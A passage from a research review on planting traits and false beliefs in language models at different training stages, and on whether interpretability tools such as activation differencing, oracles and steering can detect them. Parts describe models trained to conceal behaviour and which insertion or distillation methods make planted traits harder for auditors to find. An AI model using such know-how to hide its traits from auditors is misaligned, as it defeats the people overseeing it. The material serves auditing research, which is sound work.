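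Later training could also have repaired some of the damage. The midtrained model went through instruction tuning after it had seen the documents, and the post-hoc model did not. In the second stage of AuditBench's recipe, models train on conversations that teach them to conceal their behaviour. After this stage, belief in made-up entities in the post-hoc Qwen models fell from 60 to 49 percent, while belief in the planted entities stayed above 90 percent. Whether the order of training prevents the drift or a later stage repairs it matters for the claim that early insertion stores facts differently, but it hardly matters to someone who just wants a less damaged model.

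The choice of trait makes the result harder to generalise. Nutter and colleagues chose animal welfare because post-hoc insertion produced it most consistently across models, which may have given the post-hoc model an advantage in expressing the trait. Of the four AuditBench traits they tested on the official Qwen assistant, animal welfare also caused the most belief in made-up entities after post-hoc insertion (67 percent, compared with 53 to 61 percent for the others). The gap in reality drift might therefore be smaller for another trait.

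The 200,000 instruction examples are also only a fraction of what a commercial assistant receives, and there was no reinforcement learning. The control, which had seen no documents about the planted entities, gave them a 53 percent chance of being real, compared with 25 percent for the official assistant, so it was worse at recognising invented names. With full post-training, the midtrained model might have lost more of the trait or become better at separating fact from fiction. Nutter and colleagues' results with OLMo 3 32B also favour training on the documents before instruction tuning, although they transferred the early update instead of repeating post-training.

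### Do the same components process inserted and ordinary facts?

Causal tracing is a common way of finding where a model processes a fact. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) explains it with the prompt "The capital of Canada is", which a model should complete with "Ottawa":

1. Run the prompt normally and save the model's internal activity at each layer and token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the representation of "Canada", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
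3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activity at one place in the network, and see whether "Ottawa" comes back. Do this for each place in turn.

The indirect effect of layer $l$ at token $i$ is the probability that returns:

$$\text{IE}(l,i) = P_{\text{restored at }(l,i)}(\text{Ottawa}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Ottawa})$$

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averages this effect over many facts in four models and finds the same two important places in each. The first is the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where feed-forward layers contribute most. The second is the answer's position in the upper layers, where attention contributes most. This fits the account of recall in which the model retrieves what it has stored about the subject and then moves the answer to the position where it will be output.

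If a model stored an inserted fact the way it stores ordinary ones, tracing should find roughly the same pattern for both. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, for either early or late insertion. In a related result, Nutter and colleagues inserted documents into DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and had to train its feed-forward layers as well as its attention layers before it treated the planted entities as real. Ordinary facts also seem to depend on feed-forward layers, but this does not show that the model uses the same layers for both, or uses them in the same way.

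A comparison would also have to account for the instability of causal tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and finds that the most important layer is 16 for one, 12 for another and 20 for the third. If a planted fact peaked at layer 12 and an ordinary one at layer 16, the difference might come from the wording alone. Researchers would need to test many facts of each kind, with several wordings of each. They would also need to match the two kinds for the model's confidence in its answers, because tracing tends to give sharper results when confidence is high.

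Even a close match would not show how firmly the model believes the fact. AlphaEdit writes new associations directly into weights that are thought to store facts, but Slocum and colleagues' tests found that the resulting beliefs were shallow and inconsistent. A planted fact can probably be stored in the right place without being connected to the model's other knowledge, so researchers would have to combine tracing with tests of how the model uses the fact.

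## Are traits inserted earlier harder for interpretability tools to find?

Traits inserted earlier may be harder to find, but nobody seems to have tested this for traits inserted during pretraining. In the closest experiment, Szablewski and colleagues inserted traits during the preference-training stage of a small OLMo model instead of in a separate fine-tuning run. This usually made the traits harder to find with two of their tools. The researchers expect even earlier insertion to make detection harder still.

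### How the tools work

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. If an auditor also has a copy of the model from before the trait was inserted, they can run both copies on the same texts and subtract one set of activations from the other. Averaged over $N$ texts, the activation difference at token position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right)$$

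where $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at that position in text $x_i$. The texts usually have nothing to do with the trait. If $\bar\delta_j$ still contains information about baking, the model has shifted towards baking whatever it happens to be processing.

Auditors have several ways to turn this list of numbers into something readable:

- The logit lens applies the calculation that the model normally uses after its last layer to turn activations into next-token probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens, such as "cake" and "oven". A newer version, the Jacobian lens, corrects for differences between layers and works better on early ones.
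- Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while it processes a prompt made of repeated words, and records which word the model predicts next.
- Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers an ordinary question. If the difference encodes baking, the answer drifts towards baking.
- An activation oracle is a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. The auditor can simply ask it what the difference is about.

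The lenses and the oracle can also be applied to the activations of a single model, without a reference copy.

### Reading the training topic off unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested these methods on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

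The researchers averaged the middle-layer activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top Patchscope tokens related to the training topic. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these results to an investigating agent, GPT-5, without telling it what any model had been trained on. The agent received the token lists, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 questions. In some versions it could also send its own prompts to the models. A second language model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

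| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The traces were still readable when the researchers replaced the reference copy with the base model from before any post-training, which they did for five false facts in two models. The difference then included everything that turned the base model into an assistant, but the agent did about as well as before. Ordinary chat training, which was much larger and more varied than the narrow fine-tuning, left little or no readable trace on its own.

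### Why the traces are there

The researchers suspect overfitting, in which the model lowers its loss by representing the training topic all the time. To test this, they ran the models from before and after fine-tuning side by side and undid the change along the direction $\bar\delta$, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{after}} - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^{2}}\left(h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}\right)$$

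In all three models tested, undoing the change along this direction made the synthetic documents harder to predict, so the change had been helping the models predict them. In the Qwen and Llama models, undoing it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, as the overfitting account implies. In the Gemma model, it made web text slightly harder to predict, but so did undoing the change along unrelated directions, so that result is uninformative.

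If training on uniform documents causes the traces, adding more varied ones should reduce them. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. One web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. The researchers therefore advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns the trait. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

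Other tools benefit from the same kind of overfitting. In the discussion under Arcadia Alignment's post on damaged model organisms, independent researchers describe a method that needs no activations. They have the altered model continue many short openings, then rank the continuations by how much more probable they are under the altered model than under a reference model. The top continuations often reveal the trait and sometimes repeat training documents word for word. The researchers report that an auditor given these continuations identified AuditBench behaviours 73 percent of the time on average, and almost always in the models trained on documents. They warn that a model that had become deceptive in ordinary training would not leak information about its behaviour in this way.

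### Placing the trait in OLMo's own preference data

*The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026 and revised that October, examines how much such results depend on how a model organism was made. Szablewski and colleagues chose three harmless traits. One model treats eight false claims about baking cakes as true, another favours Italian food when the subject is food, and the third brings up submarines when the subject is military.

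They trained each trait in seven ways. Six were post-hoc and started from a model that had already been through preference training. These six used preference pairs, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, which they call integrated, has no separate fine-tuning run. They went back to the OLMo 2 checkpoint from just before preference training and repeated that stage with Ai2's 378,301 pairs of better and worse answers, after changing or adding a small number of pairs. They inserted each trait differently:

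- For Italian food, a language model rewrote the better answer in existing pairs about food, so that it featured an Italian dish. About 1.2 percent of the pairs changed.
- For submarines, they took pairs on military subjects from another dataset and rewrote the better answer to mention submarines. The original better answer became the worse one. These pairs made up 1.8 percent of the data.
- For cakes, a language model wrote new pairs that differed only in one false fact. These made up about 2.4 percent.

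They also tried swapping the labels on existing pairs where only the worse answer showed the trait. They gave this up because few traits appear in such pairs, and a swap can reward an answer that was worse for other reasons.

Training each trait in seven ways on both OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B gave 42 models. Another 14 were repeats of the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, and five were repeats of submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61. Gemma's preference data is not public, so for the Gemma models the researchers added a round of OLMo's preference training and inserted the trait there.

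### Matching how strongly the models show the trait

Whatever the training method, a trait is easier to find if the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all seven versions of a trait had similar expression rates. On 435 test prompts, the rates for almost all of the OLMo versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate. The exceptions were the cake models trained on documents, whose rates were slightly lower.

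| Trait | OLMo 2 1B before insertion | Integrated version |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Szablewski and colleagues also checked that the models rarely showed the trait on unrelated prompts. They had a language model read the models' ordinary answers and try to guess the trait. It guessed fairly well for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left those models out of the main results.

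Earlier collections of model organisms mostly lack this matching. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the AuditBench behaviours into models in several ways and found some versions easier to audit than others. But they did not equalise how strongly the versions showed the behaviour, and differences in strength could explain part of the result.

### What the tools found

Szablewski and colleagues applied oracles, steering and both lenses to activation differences measured on text mostly unrelated to the traits. For oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the trait guessed it from the tool's output, and a second model judged the guess.

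The integrated models usually had the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and steering across all three traits and both base models. With oracles, guesses about integrated models were right 10.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.1 percent for all directly trained models. The cake trait adds little evidence because most tools worked poorly on it however it was trained.

The logit lens gave less consistent results. The next table shows the average total probability, in percent, that it assigned to trait-related tokens in the OLMo models at the best of three layers.

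| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Preference pairs only | 0.07 | 0.88 | 20.8 |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| Conversations only | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.12 | Left out |
| Documents only | 2.4 | 0.04 | Left out |

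The integrated submarine model was the hardest to read, but the integrated Italian-food model was the easiest. Most of the scores for cakes and Italian food are so small that they may be noise. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise by scoring models for traits the models did not have, and many scores were no higher than this estimate. The submarine scores are the most informative. Among them, the score for conversations alone is 20 times the integrated score, although the two models mention submarines about equally often.

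Access to a reference model mattered even more than the training method. The logit lens figure for the same conversation-trained submarine model fell from 68.7 percent to about 0.001 percent when no reference was subtracted. Auditors of commercial models often have no suitable reference.

The choice of reference model also affects the results. The main tests compared every OLMo model with the checkpoint from before preference training. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the tests with a different reference, a model given normal preference training without the trait, which is their nearest equivalent to a twin run. Oracle and steering results were often similar with either reference, but logit-lens results differed widely.

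### Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide traits

Across eight comparisons with oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the trait clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the advice from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where a tenth as much unrelated data had a large effect.

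Expression matching may explain part of the conflict. The earlier experiment kept the number of synthetic documents fixed, so mixing could weaken the trait as well as the traces, as it did in Llama 3.2 1B. Szablewski and colleagues often trained the mixed models for longer to restore the trait. For example, in the preference-pair version of the cake model, they used 13,504 examples for the mixed model, half of them unrelated, and 2,688 for the unmixed one. Most of their comparisons also used conversations or preference pairs instead of documents.

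Mixing general chat data into the training data can leave its own traces. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B biased habits in answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Activation differences revealed almost nothing about these biases, even without mixing. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the models picked up the style of the chat data. In one comparison, 11.1 percent of their reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 percent of the original's. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to.

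Szablewski and colleagues found that the submarine trait was generally harder to find when they trained it on newly generated pairs instead of rewritten ones, even though the models expressed it at about the same rate. Shuffling the data made little difference for the cake models, so training noise is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which method made traits hardest to find.

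### Distilled models were harder still to read

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model is trained on answers written by a teacher. The teachers were the trained model organisms and some models that were only prompted to show the trait. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student built on the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits through hidden patterns in the text. They again matched expression rates, and reported results for 87 students, excluding the rest for incoherence or because their teachers had been excluded.

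With oracles, they identified the trait in students of trained teachers 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for directly trained models. Results depended on how the teacher had learned the trait:

| Model | Correct oracle identifications |
|---|---|
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Integrated models themselves | 10.8% |
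| Students of teachers trained on post-hoc preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

They suggest this is because post-hoc data has an unnatural style that the tools pick up. A teacher's answers show the trait in the teacher's ordinary style, so the student learns the trait without the unnatural style. However, traits were often still easy to find in students distilled from the prompted teachers, although some of those students also showed the trait in unrelated answers.

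These results weaken the case that earlier insertion is what makes a trait hard to find. Each student learned its trait in a short fine-tuning run at the very end of training, yet some students' traits were harder to find than those of the integrated models. A researcher who inserts poorly written documents during pretraining might produce a trait that is easier to find than one produced by inserting natural-looking text afterwards.

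### From preference training to pretraining

The integrated method inserts traits during post-training instead of after it. The trait data still make up at least 1.2 percent of that stage, and little or no training follows. In Hubble, all insertions together made up 0.08 percent of pretraining. Szablewski and colleagues predict that the earlier traits are inserted, the harder they would be to detect, because the training signal would be more diffuse and more entangled with everything else the model learns. They did not test this, and their models were much smaller than most assistants in use.

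Traits learned early in pretraining may not always be hard to find. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) cites a finding that directions for character traits form early in the pretraining of the 7B OLMo 3 model and can still be used to steer the finished assistant. But researchers found these directions by looking for particular traits, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know what to look for.

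No published study appears to have applied these interpretability tools to Hubble or to other pretraining twins. Nutter and colleagues midtrained one model with a planted trait and a matched control without it, but they tested the model's beliefs, preferences and abilities instead of trying to uncover the trait with oracles or steering. Recent work on model diffing, such as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), still compares a base model with its fine-tuned version.

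Hubble would be an awkward test for these tools because its insertions share no topic that could show up in an average over unrelated text. The models from *Alignment Pretraining* would be a better test because about 1 percent of their data shares a single theme and a control model exists.

Any such test would also have to account for random variation between training runs. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model five times and mapped which of its internal features tend to be active together. Fine-tuning changed the strongest links in this map by 0.057 to 0.061, on a scale where 0 means no change. Two fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Pretraining is far longer, so two pretrained models that differ only in their seed could drift further apart.

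### Does "harder to find" mean "more natural"?

A trait can be hard to find because the model barely has it. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), models whose pretraining differed by only one injected example were indistinguishable by the end of training, and no tool can find a trait that training has erased. Nutter and colleagues' midtrained model kept its trait but expressed it less strongly than the post-hoc model. If an oracle did worse on the midtrained model, the weaker trait might be the whole reason.

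Matching how often models express a trait deals with the simplest form of this problem, but two models that mention submarines equally often may still differ in how strongly the trait affects their other answers. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test the same trait at several levels of expression.

Alternatively, the trait may be strong but active only when it is relevant. Ordinary knowledge seems to work this way, since a model that knows how to bake does not need to represent cakes while processing a football report. Szablewski and colleagues found some evidence for this in 12 Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many simpler features that researchers can label. With unrelated prompts, the trait was distinguishable from noise in only one model. With prompts on military subjects that did not mention submarines, it was distinguishable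 in all five submarine models. These models evidently contained the trait in readable form, but an auditor would have had to guess the subject to find it.

A trait that cannot be detected on unrelated text resembles ordinary knowledge in that it does not affect everything the model does. Naturally acquired behaviour also seems harder to detect than planted behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a much weaker signal from political censorship in released models than from planted backdoors. This comparison is loose because censorship and backdoors are different kinds of behaviour and also have different origins.

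Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the logit lens worked better on less damaged models. They measured how much of the original model's ability remained in 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, and found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the logit lens score and general knowledge. If damage can hide a trait from a tool, a low detection score may be a sign of an unnatural model. However, the relationship varied among their medical models. Those with a racial bias were easier to read when they had kept more medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias were harder to read when they had kept more of their chat quality.

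## What does insertion during pretraining cost in compute and control?

Inserting content during pretraining can take from about 20 GPU-hours to several hundred thousand, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The total depends on the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on and the number of runs the researchers compare. Researchers also have less control than with fine-tuning, because they cannot directly set how strongly the finished model will show the inserted content.

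### Estimating the compute

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, it is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them $N$ is the number of parameters used per token.

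Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{11} = 6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens takes $2.4 \times 10^{22}$, or 40 times as many. Planting false beliefs in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model took only about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations for two passes over 160 million tokens.

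For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained each 1B model on 100 billion tokens in 1,130 GPU-hours, or about a day and a half on 32 Nvidia A100s. Each 8B model took 7,620 GPU-hours for the same number of tokens, or five days on 64 A100s. The models actually have 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, so each A100 performed about $6.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations per hour in both cases. The figures marked "about" in the table are estimates based on these runs.

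| Run | Operations | A100-hours, one run | A100-hours, three pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, 1 billion tokens | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ | About 16 | About 95 |
| 7B model, two passes over 160 million tokens | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ | About 20 | About 125 |
| 7B model, 2,500 pretraining steps from a checkpoint (10.5 billion tokens) | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ | About 680 | About 4,100 |
| 1B model, 100 billion tokens | $6.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,130 | 6,800 |
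| 8B model, 100 billion tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 7,620 | 46,000 |
| 8B model, 500 billion tokens | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ | About 38,000 | About 229,000 |

Training a twin doubles the compute, and training the pair with three random seeds triples that. Three pairs at the largest size would take more than the roughly 200,000 GPU-hours that Wei and colleagues used for all of Hubble, so it is not surprising that they trained only one pair at each size and length.

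The final runs also use only part of a project's compute. By the same estimates, training all 21 Hubble models took about 126,000 GPU-hours. Over a third of the project's total compute must have gone to other work, presumably including pilot runs and slower early versions of the training setup.

Researchers who test $K$ sets of documents in otherwise identical runs can compare them all with one control, so they need $K+1$ runs per seed instead of $2K$. They can also save compute by starting from a developer's checkpoint and running only the training after it. For the 7B OLMo 3 model, repeating midtraining and long-context extension would take about 9,700 A100-hours, compared with about 380,000 for repeating pretraining.

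For very large models, the number of GPUs needed at once can be a bigger obstacle than the total hours. Constitutional midtraining of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super processed only about a billion tokens. That took at most $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, close to the smallest Hubble run, but it used 88 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Training every parameter with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's averages. For this model that comes to 1.9 terabytes, enough to fill 24 of Hubble's A100s, without counting the memory needed to process text. Nutter and colleagues tested the released Nemotron models but could not train more at that size, so they had no post-hoc version to compare.

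### Post-training again after every change

Researchers who want to study an assistant also have to run post-training every time they change the documents, and at least once for the control.

Post-training takes longer than its token count suggests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for OLMo 3's post-training, compared with 150 billion for midtraining and long-context extension. Yet post-training the 32B model took about six times as long as midtraining it. During reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own answers one token at a time, which is slow and isn't counted in the $6ND$ formula. At nine days per version, post-training ten versions one after another would take about three months, although reusing the published settings would save some of that time.

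Many researchers use a much shorter post-training run instead. Baines and colleagues instruction-tuned each of their midtrained models separately on 100.7 million tokens in 48 steps, which comes to about 11 A100-hours for their 12B Gemma model. Ettinger and colleagues also used instruction tuning to compare candidate data mixes while developing OLMo 3's midtraining. But 100 million tokens is less than a four-hundredth of OLMo 3's post-training, so content that survives the short run might not survive the full one.

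If the effect is visible in a base model, researchers can skip post-training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which examines how models learn to combine information in a prompt instead of copying it, resumed SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, from a public checkpoint and trained five versions on a billion tokens each. The version trained with 3 percent synthetic documents gave exactly the right output 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. The effect was clear by the first checkpoint, after 50 million tokens. By the estimate above, training all five versions would take about 80 A100-hours.

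This shortcut can miss effects that appear only after fine-tuning, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments. It is safer for planted facts, which researchers can often test by having the base model complete a sentence.

### Sharing one run among many experiments

Bordt and Pawelczyk trained OLMo-2-1B-Exp for 15 days on eight Nvidia H100s, which used 2,880 GPU-hours. Ten experiments shared the run, which works out to 288 GPU-hours each. They only had to run the last tenth of the twin model's training, so the two models together used about 1.1 full runs of compute. Running the ten experiments separately, with the same twin, would have taken 10.1.

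By the formula, their run took $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so each H100 performed about as many per hour as one of Hubble's A100s, even though an H100 can in principle work about three times as fast. The training setup can matter as much as the chip, so GPU-hours from different projects are only roughly comparable.

They also saved compute by training on far fewer tokens than Ai2. Their baseline model was trained on 210 billion tokens and averaged 43.0 on 16 benchmarks, while Ai2's finished model was trained on 19 times as many and averaged 45.8. A short run can produce a reasonably capable model, but it leaves less training after the insertion, during which the model might forget the inserted content.

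Using a smaller model is riskier because its failures could be mistaken for flaws in the documents. The smallest model, with 179 million parameters, was trained on the same inserted material and could answer some questions about the planted facts, but it failed even the simplest of the inserted kind of mathematics problem. A model with 546 million parameters could solve some of these problems.

Training a larger model takes much more compute, because larger models usually train on more text as well. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that training a 7B model on proportionally more tokens would take multiple weeks on 128 H100s. That model would have 4.7 times as many parameters as theirs and train on 4.7 times as many tokens, so it would need about 22 times as much compute.

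Sharing a run has drawbacks. The experiments can interfere with each other, though Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for strong interactions with short tests that took only about 3 percent as many steps as the main run. An experiment like Tice and colleagues', in which documents about AI made up 1 percent of the training data, might be too large to share a run with other work on values. A bug in the training code or an unlucky seed also affects all ten experiments.

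Combining ten experiments in one training run also makes interpretability research harder. Researchers can measure one experiment separately by asking the model about an invented entity, but the activation difference between OLMo-2-1B-Exp and its twin combines the effects of all ten. A tool could correctly find traces of school mathematics in that difference and still reveal nothing about the planted facts. To test model diffing, researchers would have to choose input texts that bring out only one experiment, or do a separate training run.

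Adding experiments to a training run that a developer already plans to do would take almost no extra compute. The Apertus developers did this, but Bordt and Pawelczyk note that it is rare among open models. They suspect that developers worry about harming the model, although they found very little effect on overall performance in their own run.

### Setting the strength of a planted fact

A researcher who fine-tunes a finished assistant can test it during training and stop when it shows the trait often enough. When the content is inserted earlier, the model may forget some of it before pretraining ends, and post-training can then strengthen or weaken the trait. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents meant to teach compassion for animals, but the model's advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. In Minder and colleagues'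 experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning made the effect larger. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict how strong the trait will be in the assistant from a measurement taken before post-training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk dealt with forgetting during pretraining by adjusting the number of insertions as they went. They took four texts about invented entities and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Their knowledge probe has four questions about each text and measures how probable the model finds the correct answers, averaged over all four texts. After every 1,000 steps, a program does the following:

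1. It calculates the current target, $p = 0.08\,s/S$, where $s$ is the current step and $S$ is the total number of steps. The target rises steadily from 0 to 0.08.
2. It measures the value of the probe, $v$.
3. If $v$ is more than 5 percent below the target, the program doubles $n$, the number of texts to insert over the next 1,000 steps. If $v$ is more than 5 percent above it, the program halves $n$.
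4. It limits how far $n$ can move at once and keeps it between 1 and 8,192.
5. It takes the next $n$ paraphrases from the stock and schedules them for insertion.

At step 40,000 of 100,000, for example, the target is 0.032. Suppose the probe is at 0.02 and the program has been inserting 600 texts per interval. Doubling would give 1,200, but with a limit of 256 on each change, the program inserts 856. Bordt and Pawelczyk added this limit after 19,000 steps because the number of inserted texts kept spiking. After 59,000 steps, they lowered the limit to 64.

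The target of 0.08 came from short trial runs that checked how the probe related to correct answers. The probe ended at only 0.05, when the model could answer 25 percent of the factual questions, and it fluctuated considerably before then, because of either the questions or the algorithm. The method therefore did not set the strength precisely.

The program also controls only the average across texts, so the probe can be on target even if the model knows one text well and another hardly at all. A separate counter for each text would fix this, but it would need more reliable measurements of each one. Because the program measures the base model, it also cannot correct for changes during post-training. Post-training a copy of the model at every check would solve that problem, but it would take an enormous amount of compute. It would be more practical to post-train a few pilot models and use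 them to choose a target for the base model.

If a researcher repeats such a run with another seed, the program might insert more documents in one run than in the other to reach the same probe value. The models would then match in strength but differ in training data, so the researcher has to decide which to hold constant.

### Comparing models of unequal strength

Imprecise control complicates comparisons between early and late insertion. If a tool finds the trait more often in the post-hoc model, this may simply be because that model shows the trait more strongly, as it did in Nutter and colleagues' animal-welfare comparison.

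The easiest remedy is to train the early model first, measure its expression rate, and then adjust the post-hoc model to match, since the post-hoc model takes less compute to train. Szablewski and colleagues did a version of this, using the rate of their integrated models as the target for the others. Another way is to save checkpoints during post-hoc training and pick one of suitable strength. Nutter and colleagues did this in an experiment with five false facts. Their comparison model held the beliefs a little less strongly than the post-hoc model, so they chose the earliest post-hoc checkpoint that reached the same level of belief.

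The weaker post-hoc model was more damaged in at least one respect. Its belief in the planted facts was 84 percent, compared with 93 percent at the end of training, but its beliefs in real and made-up entities were also less separated, by 60 points rather than 67. Researchers cannot assume that a weaker trait comes with proportionally less damage, so they have to train a matched model and measure the damage.

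In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from Pando, a collection of model organisms that follow hidden decision rules. They kept each model's original base model and rule but changed the training method. Measures of the models' quality varied substantially with the method, even when the models followed the rule equally often. A fair comparison of early and late insertion should therefore report general abilities as well as expression rates, so that readers can tell whether a tool is responding to the trait or to damage.

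### Mistakes are expensive to correct

If a post-hoc run goes wrong, the researcher can replace the model within hours. Fully fixing a faulty pretraining run means returning to a checkpoint from before the faulty documents and training again, or restarting the whole run if the documents were included from the first token.

Training a model on corrections afterwards is not equivalent to changing its pretraining data. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned a replacement answer still accepted the old one. The removal methods that Wei and colleagues tried on Hubble damaged knowledge they were meant to preserve.

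Hubble contains a mistake of this kind. Wei and colleagues discovered that the ELLie items had no valid control only when they analysed the finished models. Retraining the four main perturbed models would have taken about 52,000 GPU-hours by the estimates above, so it is understandable that they dropped ELLie from that analysis instead.

Starting insertions later reduces how much training has to be repeated if something goes wrong. If the documents appear only in the last quarter of a run, the researcher can repeat just that quarter from a saved checkpoint. A short continued-pretraining run with the same documents and tests also makes sense before a long run, because it should reveal most errors in wording, placement or scoring.

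### Dependence on open models

Few developers release everything that outsiders need to resume a training run exactly. Pretrain Experiments works only with OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 unless it is extended, and the largest of these models has 32 billion parameters. Researchers can midtrain other open base models on new data, as Baines and colleagues did with a 110-billion-parameter GLM model, but they cannot continue the original run without its data and optimizer state.

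Outside researchers who train from scratch also work at a smaller scale than commercial developers. Wei and colleagues point out that even their longer runs are far shorter than those behind commercial models such as Llama 3. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as were used for the largest Hubble model. Training an 8B model on that much text would take over a million A100-hours at Hubble's rate.

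Larger models learn planted facts from fewer copies, and abilities missing in small models can appear in bigger ones, so a result from a 1B model may not hold for a frontier model. Developers of closed models can run these experiments on their own checkpoints, as Anthropic has, but outsiders usually cannot repeat them.

### Choosing an insertion point

The table compares the main options. The compute figures are for a single run of a 7B model on A100s, without a twin or repeated seeds.

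| Where the content goes in | Compute | Time to first result | Control of strength | Closeness to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first token | About 380,000 GPU-hours for all of OLMo 3's pretraining | Months at this size, days for a 1B model on less text | Low, because so much training follows | Closest, if the content is sparse |
| Resumed pretraining | About 680 GPU-hours for 10.5 billion tokens | Hours to days for the base model | Moderate for the base model, low for the assistant | Close, if the data, optimizer state and learning rate match |
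| Midtraining | About 9,700 GPU-hours for OLMo 3's midtraining and long-context stages, plus post-training | Days to weeks for the assistant | Moderate, because post-training can weaken or strengthen the effect | Fairly close, though the content is usually denser than in pretraining |
| Within a post-training stage | One repeated stage and any that follow it | Hours to days | Fairly high, because little training follows | Partial, since ordinary examples surround the content but it skips pretraining |
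| After post-training | One or two GPU-hours for 20 million tokens | Hours | High, because the researcher can stop at the desired rate | Least close, though mixing in ordinary text can help |

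## Can early insertion be imitated without repeating post-training?

Grafting can partly imitate early insertion. Researchers train a base model on the synthetic documents, then add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. In most tests, this does less damage than training the assistant directly on the documents, and it takes similarly little compute. But post-training never acts on the inserted content, so a grafted model can show that content far more strongly than a model that was trained on the documents before post-training.

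### How grafting works

Grafting needs two checkpoints of the same model: the base model and the assistant that the developer made from it.

1. Train the base model on the synthetic documents with the ordinary next-token loss.
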